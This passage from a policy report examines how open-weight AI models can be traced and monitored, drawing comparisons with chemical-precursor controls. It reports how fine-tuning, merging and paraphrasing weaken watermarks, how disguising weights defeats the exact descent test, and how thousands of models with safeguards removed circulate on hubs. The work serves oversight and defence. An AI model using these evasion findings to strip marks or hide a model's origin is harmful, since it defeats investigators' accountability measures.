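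Larger random numbers make the mark easier to detect but the writing worse. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) eased this trade-off by training the marked model further, with a reward for text with a high ψ and a penalty for drifting from good writing. In tests on 200-token continuations of news articles, at a false-positive rate of 1%, MarkTune detected 96% of the texts from Qwen3-4B and GaussMark detected 79%. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 98% and 71%.

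People can also change the text after a model generates it. When Zhao and colleagues used a program to translate the texts into French and back, MarkTune still detected 86% of those from Qwen and 83% of those from Llama. Heavy paraphrasing cut detection to about a quarter for both models.

In the same study, text marked with one key matched a different key only about as often as chance would predict. A developer offering a gated download could therefore give each approved recipient a copy with its own key. If a copy leaked, the developer could trace its output to that recipient. But testing many keys raises the chance of a false match. With 100 recipients and a 1% false-positive rate for each key, an innocent text has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of matching at least one. The developer would need a much stricter threshold, and so probably more text. Even then, knowing whose copy leaked may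 not help the developer find the person using it now.

### What happens to the mark when people change the model

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested whether watermarks survive when people modify the model. They marked Llama 2 7B in several ways, made common changes to each version and had it write 100 texts of 200 tokens. The table gives the share of texts they detected at a 5% false-positive rate for GaussMark and a green-list watermark trained into the weights.

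| Change to the model | Green list in the weights | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Removal of half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| 2,500 steps of full further training on mathematics | 55% | 66% |
| 2,500 steps of full further training on general web text | 22% | 29% |

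Compression and the removal of weights do little harm to the mark because both are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, while further training is not. After 2,500 steps of training on web text, the share of marked texts detected fell from 99% to below 30%, while one unmarked text in twenty was still wrongly flagged. Each figure is based on only 100 texts, so differences of a few points mean little, but this fall is far too large to be noise.

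The mark also fades fastest in text about the subject of the new training. Gloaguen and colleagues measured the figures above on news text, and detection was considerably worse when the model trained on mathematics wrote about mathematics. This makes misuse harder to detect, because someone who adapts a model for a harmful task will mostly use it for that task.

More extensive watermark training makes the watermark somewhat more likely to survive further training. The same researchers taught the watermark to a small model based on GPT-2 with about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of further training on mathematics, they still detected 91% of texts at the 5% rate, compared with 66% for the usual method. The gain was smaller after the same amount of training on web text, at 84% compared with 73%. Training a large model this way would be expensive.

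Newer methods last longer. MarkTune's signal fades about as fast as GaussMark's under a light form of further training, but it starts out stronger and was still fairly easy to detect after 1,500 steps. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports better detection than GaussMark and two other methods through 2,500 steps, though all weakened. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents the first watermark designed to survive merging and tests it through several rounds of merging with several models. It also finds that merging with the unmarked original approximates the worst case well, so the merging figures in the table probably understate how well watermarks survive ordinary users' merges.

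The 2,500 steps in the OpenStamp test covered about 60 million tokens. By the estimate used earlier for training, that takes around 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations on a model with 7 billion parameters, or about seven hours on a processor doing 10¹⁴ operations a second. A watermark in the weights can therefore help when people don't know or care that it is there, but it should not be expected to survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

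### Testing whether two models are related

An investigator who has the weights of two models can compare them directly, even if neither was marked. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) starts from the null hypothesis that the two sets of weights are independent, as they are if each model began training from its own random numbers.

Their test relies on the order of the hidden units in each layer. A layer contains thousands of these units, small calculators that respond to different patterns in the text. Which unit learns which pattern is set by chance at the start of training, so unit 17 in one model would resemble unit 17 in an independently trained model only by coincidence. Further training changes what the units do but not their order, so unit 17 in a derivative still resembles unit 17 in its parent model.

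The test takes the same layer from both models and measures how similar each unit in the first is to each unit in the second. It then pairs the units off one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. If dᵢ is the difference between unit i's number and its partner's, and h is the number of units, the statistic is Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

If every unit's partner has the same number, every dᵢ is zero and r is 1. For independent models, the pairing is random and r is close to 0. A standard formula turns r into a p-value, the probability that independent models would score at least as high. Another formula combines the p-values from all the layers. An investigator who declares a match only when p is below 0.001 will wrongly match one in a thousand pairs of unrelated models. This error rate is exact, whatever data the models learned from, provided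 that the training method treated all the units in a layer alike, as standard methods do.

Zhu and colleagues ran this test on 21 public models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. The test correctly distinguished all 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones. For the reported pairs of Llama 2 and a related model, the p-values were too small for the computer to represent, below about 10⁻³⁰⁷. One of these derivatives, Llemma, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derived from Llama 2 70B.

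Comparing models' outputs is much less reliable. By one standard measure, the outputs of CodeLlama, a derivative of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than did those of two independently trained models. Unrelated models trained on similar data can also produce similar text, much as two drug laboratories using the same process can make drugs with similar chemical profiles.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the exact test without changing how the model behaves. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that withstands many such disguises and can compare models with different architectures. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, and it still detected the relationship after the researchers replaced individual layers with newly trained ones. Unlike the exact test, however, it has an error rate that does not follow from theory. It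 performed well on the 141 unrelated pairs, but these are too few to confirm an error rate of 0.1%, since even a test with a 1% error rate would make only one or two mistakes among them.

A match shows that two models are related, but not which came first, and both may derive from a third. Neither test will find a model that was trained to imitate another's answers, because its weights started from different random values. A watermark may reveal such a copy. Zhao and colleagues trained an unmarked model to copy a marked one of the same design, and the copy acquired most of the watermark's strength.

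### Testing a model that nobody outside can inspect

A company may run a derivative on its own servers and never publish the weights, so an investigator can see only the model's answers. One solution is for the developer to plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase. Anyone who suspects a service can then type the phrase and check for that reply. However, the developer has to plan this in advance and alter the model.

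*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprint that ordinary training leaves in a model, so the developer doesn't have to add one. A model memorizes text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is random and no independent model should reflect it. The investigator takes a sample of the original model's training texts, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and correlates those probabilities with the order in which the texts were used to train the original model. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the original training run, and the p-value is again exact.

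The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but the test can detect it clearly with enough texts. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 derivatives of two model families, Pythia and OLMo, and got p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six. The three weakest results came from small models whose further training had badly damaged their general ability, so escaping the test this way would also make the model worse. The test also indicated, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that a Pythia model researchers often use had been trained on a different version of its dataset than the one named in its documentation.

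Tracing a copy from its text alone is much harder. One version of the test looks for short phrases that the text shares with each part of the training data. Even when Pythia had generated the text, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens and fell to 0.002 only with 6.4 million. The test therefore can't trace a single social media account, though a developer might use it to estimate how much of a whole platform's text came from its model. Another version needs only a few hundred tokens, but the developer has to repeat the last part of training several times with the data in a different order. In small-scale tests, this version also lost its statistical power once the suspect had trained the model further on about 1% as much data as the original run.

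All of these versions require knowing the order of the training data. A developer can run them privately, but outsiders usually can't, since developers rarely disclose enough about that data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of a harmless part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others could check its claim.

| Signal | Usually survives | Weakens or fails after |
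|---|---|---|
| Watermark added during writing | Light editing of the text | Use of the weights without the watermarking program |
| Watermark in the weights | Compression, removal of some weights | Merging, long further training, heavy paraphrasing |
| Similarity of weights | Long further training | Deliberate disguise (exact test); imitation by a new model |
| Memory of training order | Most further training, if the investigator can question the model | Training that damages the model; too little text |

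### How often a match is right

How far a hub can trust a match depends on both the test's error rate and how rare true matches are. Suppose a hub stores 2 million models, of which 20,000 are undeclared derivatives of a certain family and the other 1,980,000 are unrelated to it. A test that catches 90% of the derivatives will find 18,000.

| False-positive rate | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are right |
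|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18,000 | 19,800 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 18,000 | 1,980 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 18,000 | 198 | 99% |

At a 1% error rate, a hub that acted on every match would accuse more innocent uploaders than guilty ones. The share of correct matches falls further when undeclared derivatives are rarer. If there were only 2,000 of them, about 47% of the matches from the test with a 0.1% error rate would be correct.

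The calculation assumes one test per model, but a real search would involve many. If a hub compared every upload with the 1,916 original models in Xu and colleagues' study at a 0.1% error rate, an unrelated model would collect about two false matches on average. To keep the chance of any false match at 0.1% per upload, the hub would have to set the threshold for each comparison at about one in two million. Zhu and colleagues' exact test can easily meet that threshold, since its p-values for related models were hundreds of orders of magnitude smaller. Base rates are therefore manageable when nobody has disguised the weights, but they are a serious problem for the test that withstands disguise, whose error rate nobody has measured as precisely, and for watermarks in short texts. At the 5% false-positive rate in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, a platform that scanned a million human-written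 posts would flag 50,000.

Casper and colleagues point out that a single comparison takes little computing, but that charting a whole hub with current methods would take millions of comparisons. Comparing all 2 million models with one another would take about 2 trillion. Checking new uploads against a list of known originals is far more practical. If 3,000 models arrived in a day and each comparison took one second, checking them against 1,916 originals would take about 67 processors running all day. Merged models would remain difficult to trace, because researchers still lack good ways to work out how much each parent contributed.

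### Few developers report using these tools

In October 2025, Casper and colleagues identified the ten most-downloaded organisations on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose model that year, and read the technical report on each one's most popular model family. These families included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. None of the reports mentioned watermarks, fingerprints or any other way of tracing the model, and neither did the reports on several image and video generators that people often use for deepfakes. Developers may have used such methods without writing about them, and they have some reason not to disclose methods that rely on a secret key. But six of the ten reports did describe filtering training data for safety, so most of these developers were willing to report at least one safety measure.

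Developers' incentives resemble those of the explosives makers. A developer that marks its model pays for the work and gets slightly worse writing from the model, while investigators and the public get most of the benefit. Misusers can also choose an unmarked model, just as bombers in the United States could use untagged powder.

Opinion among developers may be shifting. Z.ai, whose GLM-4.5 was among the ten, has since helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which recommends tracing methods because they make anonymous misuse harder and help establish a model's origin after an incident. AISI also accepts that people can get around these methods with some effort. It compares them to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though some burglars wear gloves. It thinks the main obstacle is building the methods into the platforms that distribute models. That seems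 right for tests of descent, which already work well on undisguised models and don't depend on the developer marking the model. A hub has the weights of every model it stores, so it could start running these tests on new uploads now.

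## Watching model hubs, marketplaces and hosting services

Comparing weights helps only after someone has found a model to compare. Outsiders can still see copies of open-weight models on hubs, on marketplaces for image models, at inference hosts, and on private servers that their owners have left open to the internet. Drug-control authorities also watch a few places where goods appear, mainly borders, and have used a shared online system to do this since 2006.

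### A notice before the shipment leaves

INCB runs PEN Online, a system that lets an importing country stop a shipment of a scheduled substance before it leaves.

1. A company that wants to export the substance applies to its own government.
2. That government enters a pre-export notice in the system, with details of the seller, the buyer, the substance and the amount.
3. The importing government checks whether the buyer is genuine and has a permit. For some precursors, officials can compare the amount with the importing country's own estimate of its yearly lawful needs.
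4. If something looks wrong, the importing government objects before a deadline, and the exporting government can hold the shipment.

Exporting countries must send these notices to any government that has asked for them. By November 2024, 122 governments had formally asked, according to INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture of Narcotic Drugs* (2025).

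INCB counts about 500,000 notices since 2006 and says that the receiving governments viewed 85% of them, leaving about 75,000 unopened. The system monitored nearly 28,000 shipments in 2024. *UN drug alert stops shipment* (Mishra, 2026) gives a figure of over 34,000 for 2025, though the two totals may have been counted differently. Importing governments objected to 8% of notices in the year to November 2024. Most of these objections concerned paperwork, and most of the shipments later went ahead, so the objection rate is a poor measure of how much trafficking the system prevents.

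The best evidence for the system is a single case. In March 2025 authorities used it to stop three tonnes of a chemical from which traffickers could have made an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tonnes of fentanyl. The UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people across the globe* (2026) notes that the chemical had been under international control only since December 2024. If the order had come four months earlier, the exporting country would have had no treaty duty to send a notice.

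Police and customs officers who seize a precursor, find a laboratory or stop a suspicious shipment can also post the details on a second INCB platform, where investigators elsewhere look for the same companies or methods. About 700 people in 130 countries and territories use it. In the year to November 2024, they posted more than 500 incidents involving 147 substances, only 18 of which were under international control.

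### What gets past the notices

The largest gap seems to be that designer precursors mostly ship without any notice. INCB opened a voluntary version of the notice system for unlisted chemicals in 2022, and governments had sent 2,400 notices through it by mid-2025.

The system also excludes domestic trade and trade within a common market such as the EU's, which does not count as international. INCB describes an Indian manufacturer whose director was arrested on charges of diverting 475 kilograms of pseudoephedrine by leaving it out of the capsules that were supposed to contain it. In Romania, a company supplied medicines to a methamphetamine network. The country's stated yearly need for raw ephedrine rose from one tonne in 2021 to over eight in 2022, then fell to zero after police broke up the network. INCB thinks the company's orders may explain the rise. If so, the traffickers had inflated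 the estimate that officials use to spot unusual orders.

Smugglers avoid the paperwork. In 2023 Dutch officers in Rotterdam seized two tonnes of ephedrine labelled as talcum powder. Someone in Afghanistan had extracted it from a wild plant, so it had never been in lawful trade.

Online sellers reach buyers directly and mail small parcels. Two managers of the Chinese company Amarvel Biotech sold over 200 kilograms of fentanyl precursors to American buyers in about eight months, and investigators seized 12 of the company's website domains, according to Partnership for Safe Medicines (2025). INCB has started building software that searches public websites for such offers. US authorities have also focused on carriers. DEA's *Diversion News* (2025) reports that a freight company in North Carolina paid $400,000 to settle allegations that it had shipped chemicals from Chinese companies to Texas,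 and that the agency then contacted about 520 logistics firms in that state.

Even inside the system, a forged document can be enough to get a shipment released. In January 2024 France sent a notice for 500 kilograms each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine bound for Libya. Neither the seller nor the buyer seemed to have traded in these chemicals before. The Libyan authorities found that the import permit was forged and objected before the deadline, but the French authorities had already released the goods after receiving an email, supposedly from a Libyan health official, that vouched for the order. The shipment never reached Libya, and there is no record of it leaving the EU.

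A model needs no permit and crosses borders in minutes, so nobody could run a notice system for all copies. The closest equivalent to a customs post is a hub's upload page, where a company with a legal address receives the file. In one respect the hub is better placed than a customs officer, because it keeps the whole file and can examine it without hurry.

### What a hub's pages reveal

Anyone can read most of what a hub knows about a model.

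| Signal | What it suggests | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Name, tags and description | What the uploader wants people to find it for | Uploaders can choose harmless words |
| Declared base model | Which developer's model it derives from | Uploaders can leave it out or lie |
| Example images | What the model is meant to make | They may be tamer than its usual output |
| Download count | Rough popularity | It includes repeats and automated downloads |
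| Other uploads by the account | Whether this is a habit or a one-off | A new account has no history |

Mai, Heine and colleagues warn in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) that uploaders supply many of these signals themselves and can easily falsify them. The signals are also lost when a model moves to a file-sharing site or a private forum. They work best on uploaders who want strangers to find their models, and many do. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (November 2025), Casper told an audience that searching Hugging Face for either of two common labels would turn up some 7,000 models that people had trained to have no safeguards.

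The latest count, in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), is 12,360 repositories (pages with their files) published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. 10a Labs staff searched the site with 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything from 15 prolific uploaders. They then used a language model to sort the resulting 17,727 repositories, and it rejected 30% as irrelevant.

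| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original models with safeguards removed | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Training datasets | 178 |

The total is about 0.6% of the roughly two million models on the site, and it counts many models more than once. The count of 3,471 originals is closer to the number of distinct models, but it is also uncertain because nobody checked the sorting by hand or measured its error rate. The evidence of growth is stronger. Uploaders published about 89 originals a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month afterward, once software had made the work easier.

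A label is also weak evidence of what a model does. An earlier study by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, found that models of this kind complied with 74% of unsafe requests and refused the rest. A missing safeguard doesn't prove a criminal purpose either, since novelists and security researchers also want fewer refusals. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub built with these models. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classed the rest as ambiguous, and the most common kind was a general chatbot.

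Most people who made an original published only one, but three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, which can run on ordinary computers. A hub could therefore have covered about half of the copies by reviewing those three accounts. However, one of them had converted more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 were of this kind. Shutting that account down would also have removed thousands of ordinary models, so the hub would need to review the files one by one.

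### Image models of real people

People who adapt image models usually publish a small add-on file that teaches the model a style, an object or one person's face. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the add-ons and other variants made to depict real people, starting with every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a large marketplace for image models. They found 34,439, which people had downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Not all of the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

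Of the 34,439 models, about 14.5% were tagged "sexy", 77 were tagged "nude" and 46 were tagged "nsfw". These tags give only a minimum for the number made for sexual deepfakes, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people and anyone who made a model for that purpose had a reason to leave the tag off. The true number lies somewhere between that minimum and 34,439, so the data don't support the often cited figure of 35,000 models for sexual deepfakes.

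The researchers then labelled 15,349 of the more popular variants of two model families by hand, using their names and descriptions. They did not generate any images, for ethical reasons. Of the variants that depicted real people, 96% depicted women.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Variants made to depict real people | 197 | 1,884 |
| Share | 4% | 18% |

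Hugging Face's rules forbade content published without the consent of the people in it. Civitai's rules at the time covered the images on display, so an uploader could offer a model of a real woman as long as the sample pictures were decent. The stricter rule may have kept such models off Hugging Face, or their makers may have preferred the site where the customers were. Comparing two sites at one moment cannot show which explanation is right.

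Civitai also let users offer payment for a model or image they wanted, which left a public record of demand. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. A language model flagged those that seemed to ask for a real person, and a human reviewer checked each one and confirmed 323, or about 7% of all the requests. This probably undercounts the worst cases, because the language model would not process explicit images. For the 43% of requests that came with adult pictures, it was given only the title and description. The reviewer confirmed 24 of the 31 requests flagged in that group, compared with 299 confirmed among the requests with milder pictures.

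There is much less data on child abuse material. Hawkins and colleagues found no models in their study designed for photorealistic images of minors. They report that Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for abuse material and was removing five to ten a month. These are the company's own numbers, and one person may have made many of the attempts. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, has observed that offenders prefer open models because they work offline on the offender's own device, where nobody moderates them. A low count on a public marketplace is therefore weak evidence that few offenders use such models.

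Researchers may also commit a crime by testing whether a model can make this material. England and Wales created a defence in 2026 for government-approved organisations, but Mai and colleagues report that it was not yet in operation, and the United States has no equivalent. Anyone counting such models therefore has to rely on their names and descriptions.

### What the law asks of hubs

Lawmakers wrote the duties on websites mostly with images in mind. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, services where users share content must take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering child abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, and must remove such content once they know of it. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to act on a valid removal request within 48 hours and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

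It is unclear whether a model counts as an image. British and American guidance treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image, which stops people from hiding pictures in a zip file. But unlike a zip file, which yields only the pictures someone put into it, a model's weights can produce countless pictures that nobody has made yet.

England and Wales partly avoided the problem by banning the tools directly. A 2026 law makes it an offence to create, possess or distribute an image generator made with the intention of producing child abuse material, and another provision covers tools that generate intimate images of adults without their consent. The child-abuse offence depends on what the tool was made for, so it does not cover a general model that could be misused. This protects ordinary developers, but a hub has to infer the intention from the name, description and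 sample pictures, all of which the uploader controls.

A hub can search new uploads for known terms in several languages, compare their weights with those of models it has already removed, and look at an account's other uploads when one is clearly abusive. It could also ask anyone who uploads a model of an identifiable person for evidence of consent, as Hawkins and colleagues propose. None of these checks requires reading private messages, but they hardly ever show how people used a model, only what it is for.

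### Companies that run models for others

An inference host, by contrast, may know nothing about who made a derivative model, but it receives every request its customers send. It can use this access in three ways.

- It can check identity before opening an account. An email address and a payment card are the minimum, and for business customers the host can look up the company's registration. Checks also help it notice that twenty accounts share one card.
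- It can keep logs, which may record only the time, the model and the number of tokens, or may include the text of each request and answer.
- It can look for abuse by having a program score requests, or patterns across many requests, and passing the worst to an employee.

Cloud companies that rent out processors see less, because the customer installs the model and the company's bill records hours of use, not what the model wrote. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require these companies to verify large customers, keep records and report high-risk customers, as banks do. The proposal focused on training frontier models and left running models for later. Customers who train frontier models are fairly easy to check because they are few and need huge amounts of computing.

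Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, explains why the idea does not fully transfer to model hosts. A host receives a very large number of small requests, many of them generated by software, and a user can avoid attention by spreading requests over many accounts. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling the use of models and judged that the technology behind fifteen is already in commercial use. That readiness depends on the host cooperating and the user having only low or medium skill. A second person rated seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five, so the ratings are reasonable but remain matters of judgment.

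The condition about cooperation matters because some hosts use a lack of safeguards as a selling point. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai commissioned a model with most of its refusals removed and sells access to it alongside mainstream models. Lawful adults may want such a service, and Venice.ai could still check its customers' identities. But a misuser turned away by a careful host can go to another, so a duty on hosts would have to apply to all of them in a country, and it would still not cover hosts abroad. Hosts should also learn from the Libyan order not to rely on a customer's documents until they have confirmed them through a channel they found themselves.

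The larger a model is, the more of its users need a host. GLM-5.3 is too large for most home computers, so most people who want it will pay a host by the token or rent processors. A model with 8 billion parameters at four bits each takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on a laptop. People who remove safeguards cater to users who run models on their own computers, and 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs found held models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

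Small models also catch up with the best ones within a year, and large open models do so in hacking skill within four to seven months. If both figures held for the same skill, people would wait at most five to eight months between being able to download a model with a given ability and being able to run one at home. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI measured general ability and AISI measured hacking. Still, it suggests that watching hosts can help for some months at each new level of skill, and that monitors have to move on to the next large model as the last one's abilities reach home computers.

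### Servers left open to the internet

Some people run a model on their own server and, often by mistake, leave it open to anyone. Programs that serve models usually receive requests through a standard port, which is a numbered connection point on the computer. Scanning companies regularly try these ports across the internet and record which machines answer. Many exposed servers list the models they hold without requiring a password.

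Counts of open servers depend heavily on the method. In September 2025 Cisco's security group Talos searched a database of scans for Ollama, a popular program for running models, and found about 1,100 open servers. Only around a fifth had a model ready to answer. In January 2026 the security company SentinelOne and the scanning company Censys reported about 175,000 in 130 countries, found over 293 days. A short search misses machines that are switched off at the time, while a long one may count the same machine several times because many home connections change their address.

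Scans help track which models people run outside the big hosts and whether a new release is spreading. If a server also returns a hash, a short code computed from the model file, an investigator can match the file to one on a hub even if its owner has renamed it.

Scans are much worse at finding misuse. They do not reveal what anyone has asked the model, and sending it test questions may count as unauthorised access. The owner of an open server may be a victim, since strangers can use it at the owner's expense and leave the owner's address in the records. Above all, a scan reaches only machines that answer. It misses anyone who sets a password, puts the server behind a firewall or runs the model on a laptop, and a careful criminal will take at least one of these steps.

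### Estimating what nobody has found

Each search finds only part of what exists, but comparing two searches can give an idea of how much both missed. Biologists use this method to count fish. Suppose one team searches a hub and finds 600 harmful variants, and another team, working independently, finds 500. Of these, 200 are on both lists.

The second team found 200 of the first team's 600, or one third. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 500 variants are also one third of the total, which must be about 1,500. In general, with n₁ and n₂ for the two counts and m for the overlap,

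N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 600 × 500 / 200 = 1,500

Together the teams saw 600 + 500 − 200 = 900 different variants out of an estimated 1,500, so about 600 remain unseen and their coverage is 60%. If chance were the only source of error, the estimate would fall within about 130 of the true total 95% of the time.

The estimate assumes that every variant is equally easy to find and that a variant found by one team is no more likely to be found by the other. Both assumptions fail when people deliberately hide variants. Suppose 1,000 variants have obvious names and each team finds half of them, while another 1,000 have misleading names and each team finds only one in twenty.

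| | Actual number | Found by each team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious names | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Misleading names | 1,000 | 50 | 2 or 3 |
| All | 2,000 | 550 | about 252 |

The formula gives 550 × 550 / 252, or about 1,200, when the real number is 2,000. Both teams find many of the same easy-to-find variants, and this large overlap makes their coverage look better than it is. Variants that no search could find, such as those shared in a private chat group, would not affect the estimate, however many there were. The result is best read as an estimate of the variants people are offering more or less openly.

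The estimate can also come out too high if the overlap shrinks because a hub deletes some variants between the two sweeps, or because the teams fail to recognise a renamed copy as the same model. Teams can reduce these errors by searching in the same week and matching files by their weights. To reduce the underestimate caused by hiding, they can search in different ways. For example, one team can use keywords while the other tests which uploads descend from a known abusive model.

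Nobody seems to have done this for models without safeguards, although the data needed is nearly available. 10a Labs cites two earlier sweeps, one of 8,608 models and one of 11,000, and adds its own of 12,360 repositories. It doesn't report how much the three overlap, and they cover different periods, so the numbers can't be combined. If the teams shared their lists, they could at least estimate coverage for the months their sweeps have in common.

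### Reading people's prompts

The most serious objection to monitoring hosts is privacy. People ask models about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and companies paste in confidential files. A host that stores all of this becomes a target for thieves, and governments could use the records to see what their critics are writing. Ansari points out that checking individual requests intrudes on users far more than checking training runs does, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology.

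Egan and Heim argue that oversight of cloud computing needs no privacy trade-off because the company already knows how much computing each customer uses. Their argument holds for quantities but not for prompts, because a record of forty processors used for three hours doesn't show what the customer was doing. For the same reason, such a record would rarely be enough to identify a misuser.

A host can inspect requests without keeping most of them. A program scores each request and deletes it unless the score is very high, and an employee reads only those that remain. This removes most of the danger from theft, but it is still intrusive, since a stranger will read flagged requests from some innocent people. Customers also have to trust the host to delete requests as promised.

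Anyone who dislikes inspection can run an open model privately, as its defenders can also point out, but a village clinic would have to settle for a much smaller model than GLM-5.3, which a large hospital can run. It seems fairer to match the level of inspection to the danger. Every customer would verify their identity, automatic content checks would apply only to the few models with strong hacking or biological capabilities, and hospitals or law firms that accept an outside audit could be exempt from having their text read.

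### Whether pressure drives misuse out of sight

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative moves people from places that outsiders can partly audit to places where outsiders can see almost nothing. The chemical trade offers some support for this argument. NSDPI's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026) found that overall shipment volume had been broadly stable since 2020, while routes, sending companies and chemicals had all changed.

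Gomes's own evidence is less relevant. It includes the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of AI chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people get around restrictions, but they don't show what happens when a hub enforces its rules, because chip smugglers and office workers have different options from someone looking for a model that makes abusive images.

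Civitai's ban on models of real people in May 2025, made under pressure from payment companies, was a more direct test of displacement. By July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where users had uploaded them again. These models had moved quickly, but to another public site with staff and a complaints page. They were a small part of the more than 34,000 that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. The rest may be in private archives or on people's own disks, and nobody knows how many people still use them.

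Ease of access seems to matter to many users. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications built on models without safeguards rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began months before the jump in uploads, at about the time Ollama's library was making such models simple to install. The timing alone doesn't show that easier installation caused the rise, and interest in AI was growing generally. But if developers choose models for convenience, making a model less convenient to use should deter some of them.

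How much a hub gains by enforcing its rules therefore depends on who is misusing the models. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate will often give up if the first two websites don't have what he needs. There are many such cases. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. But a group that trades child abuse material or plans break-ins for money will move to a private channel, and the police will lose whatever they could have learned from its public uploads. Gomes accepts that supervised alternatives would keep more ordinary activity visible to auditors, and that people determined to avoid oversight would leave anyway.

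## Detecting suspicious use and reporting it

People who notice misuse often cannot stop it themselves, so it has to be reported to those who can. A suspicious-transaction report notifies the authorities that an order or use looks like diversion. The EU requires these reports from sellers of explosives precursors, and a very similar US rule covers wholesalers of opioid painkillers. The US rule failed for years while people died, and the lawsuits that followed documented why.

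### What a seller of explosives precursors must report

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) applies to every business that supplies a listed precursor, whether it charges for it or gives it away. The seller must report a transaction if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the buyer means to make explosives. It has to consider all the circumstances, and in particular whether the customer

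- is unclear about what the product is for;
- seems unfamiliar with that use or cannot explain it plausibly;
- wants quantities, combinations or concentrations that are unusual for lawful use;
- is unwilling to prove identity or address;
- insists on an unusual method of payment, such as a large amount of cash.

The seller must report a transaction within 24 hours of considering it suspicious, even if the sale fell through. The report goes to a national contact point that must be reachable day and night, and includes the customer's identity, if known, and all the details that aroused suspicion. The seller may refuse the sale, but the reporting rule does not require it to.

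The 24-hour reporting period starts when the seller becomes suspicious, so a seller that pays no attention would never have to report anything. The regulation therefore also requires sellers to have procedures for detecting suspicious transactions and to instruct their sales staff. Inspectors can check both before any attack happens.

Online marketplaces have a lighter version of these duties. A marketplace only connects buyers with sellers, so it does not have to check anyone's identity or licence. It must tell its sellers what the law requires, help them comply and, like them, detect and report suspicious transactions. The regulation's preamble says that this should not become a duty to monitor everything on the site, and that a marketplace with reasonable procedures should not be liable for a transaction it missed. Lawmakers are considering stricter rules for drug precursors. The Brussels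 Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reports that two committees of the European Parliament backed draft rules in November that would require marketplaces to verify sellers' authorisations before a listing goes live.

A model hub is a similar intermediary, but the five warning signs would hardly work there. People who download a free model don't have to explain themselves, prove who they are or pay, and everyone takes the same quantity, one copy. An inference host could use most of the signs, because it opens accounts, takes payments and knows how much each customer uses.

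### What the reports have achieved

There is little public evidence on how well the European system works. An earlier regulation, from 2013, introduced the duty to report. The European Commission found that every member state had set up a contact point by January 2017, and a European Parliament summary records that member states were receiving more reports. The increase could mean that shops had become more alert or that more people were trying to buy the chemicals. The *Explanatory Memorandum* to the Commission's 2018 proposal for a new regulation noted the same increase, but added that criminals were still making explosives from these chemicals.

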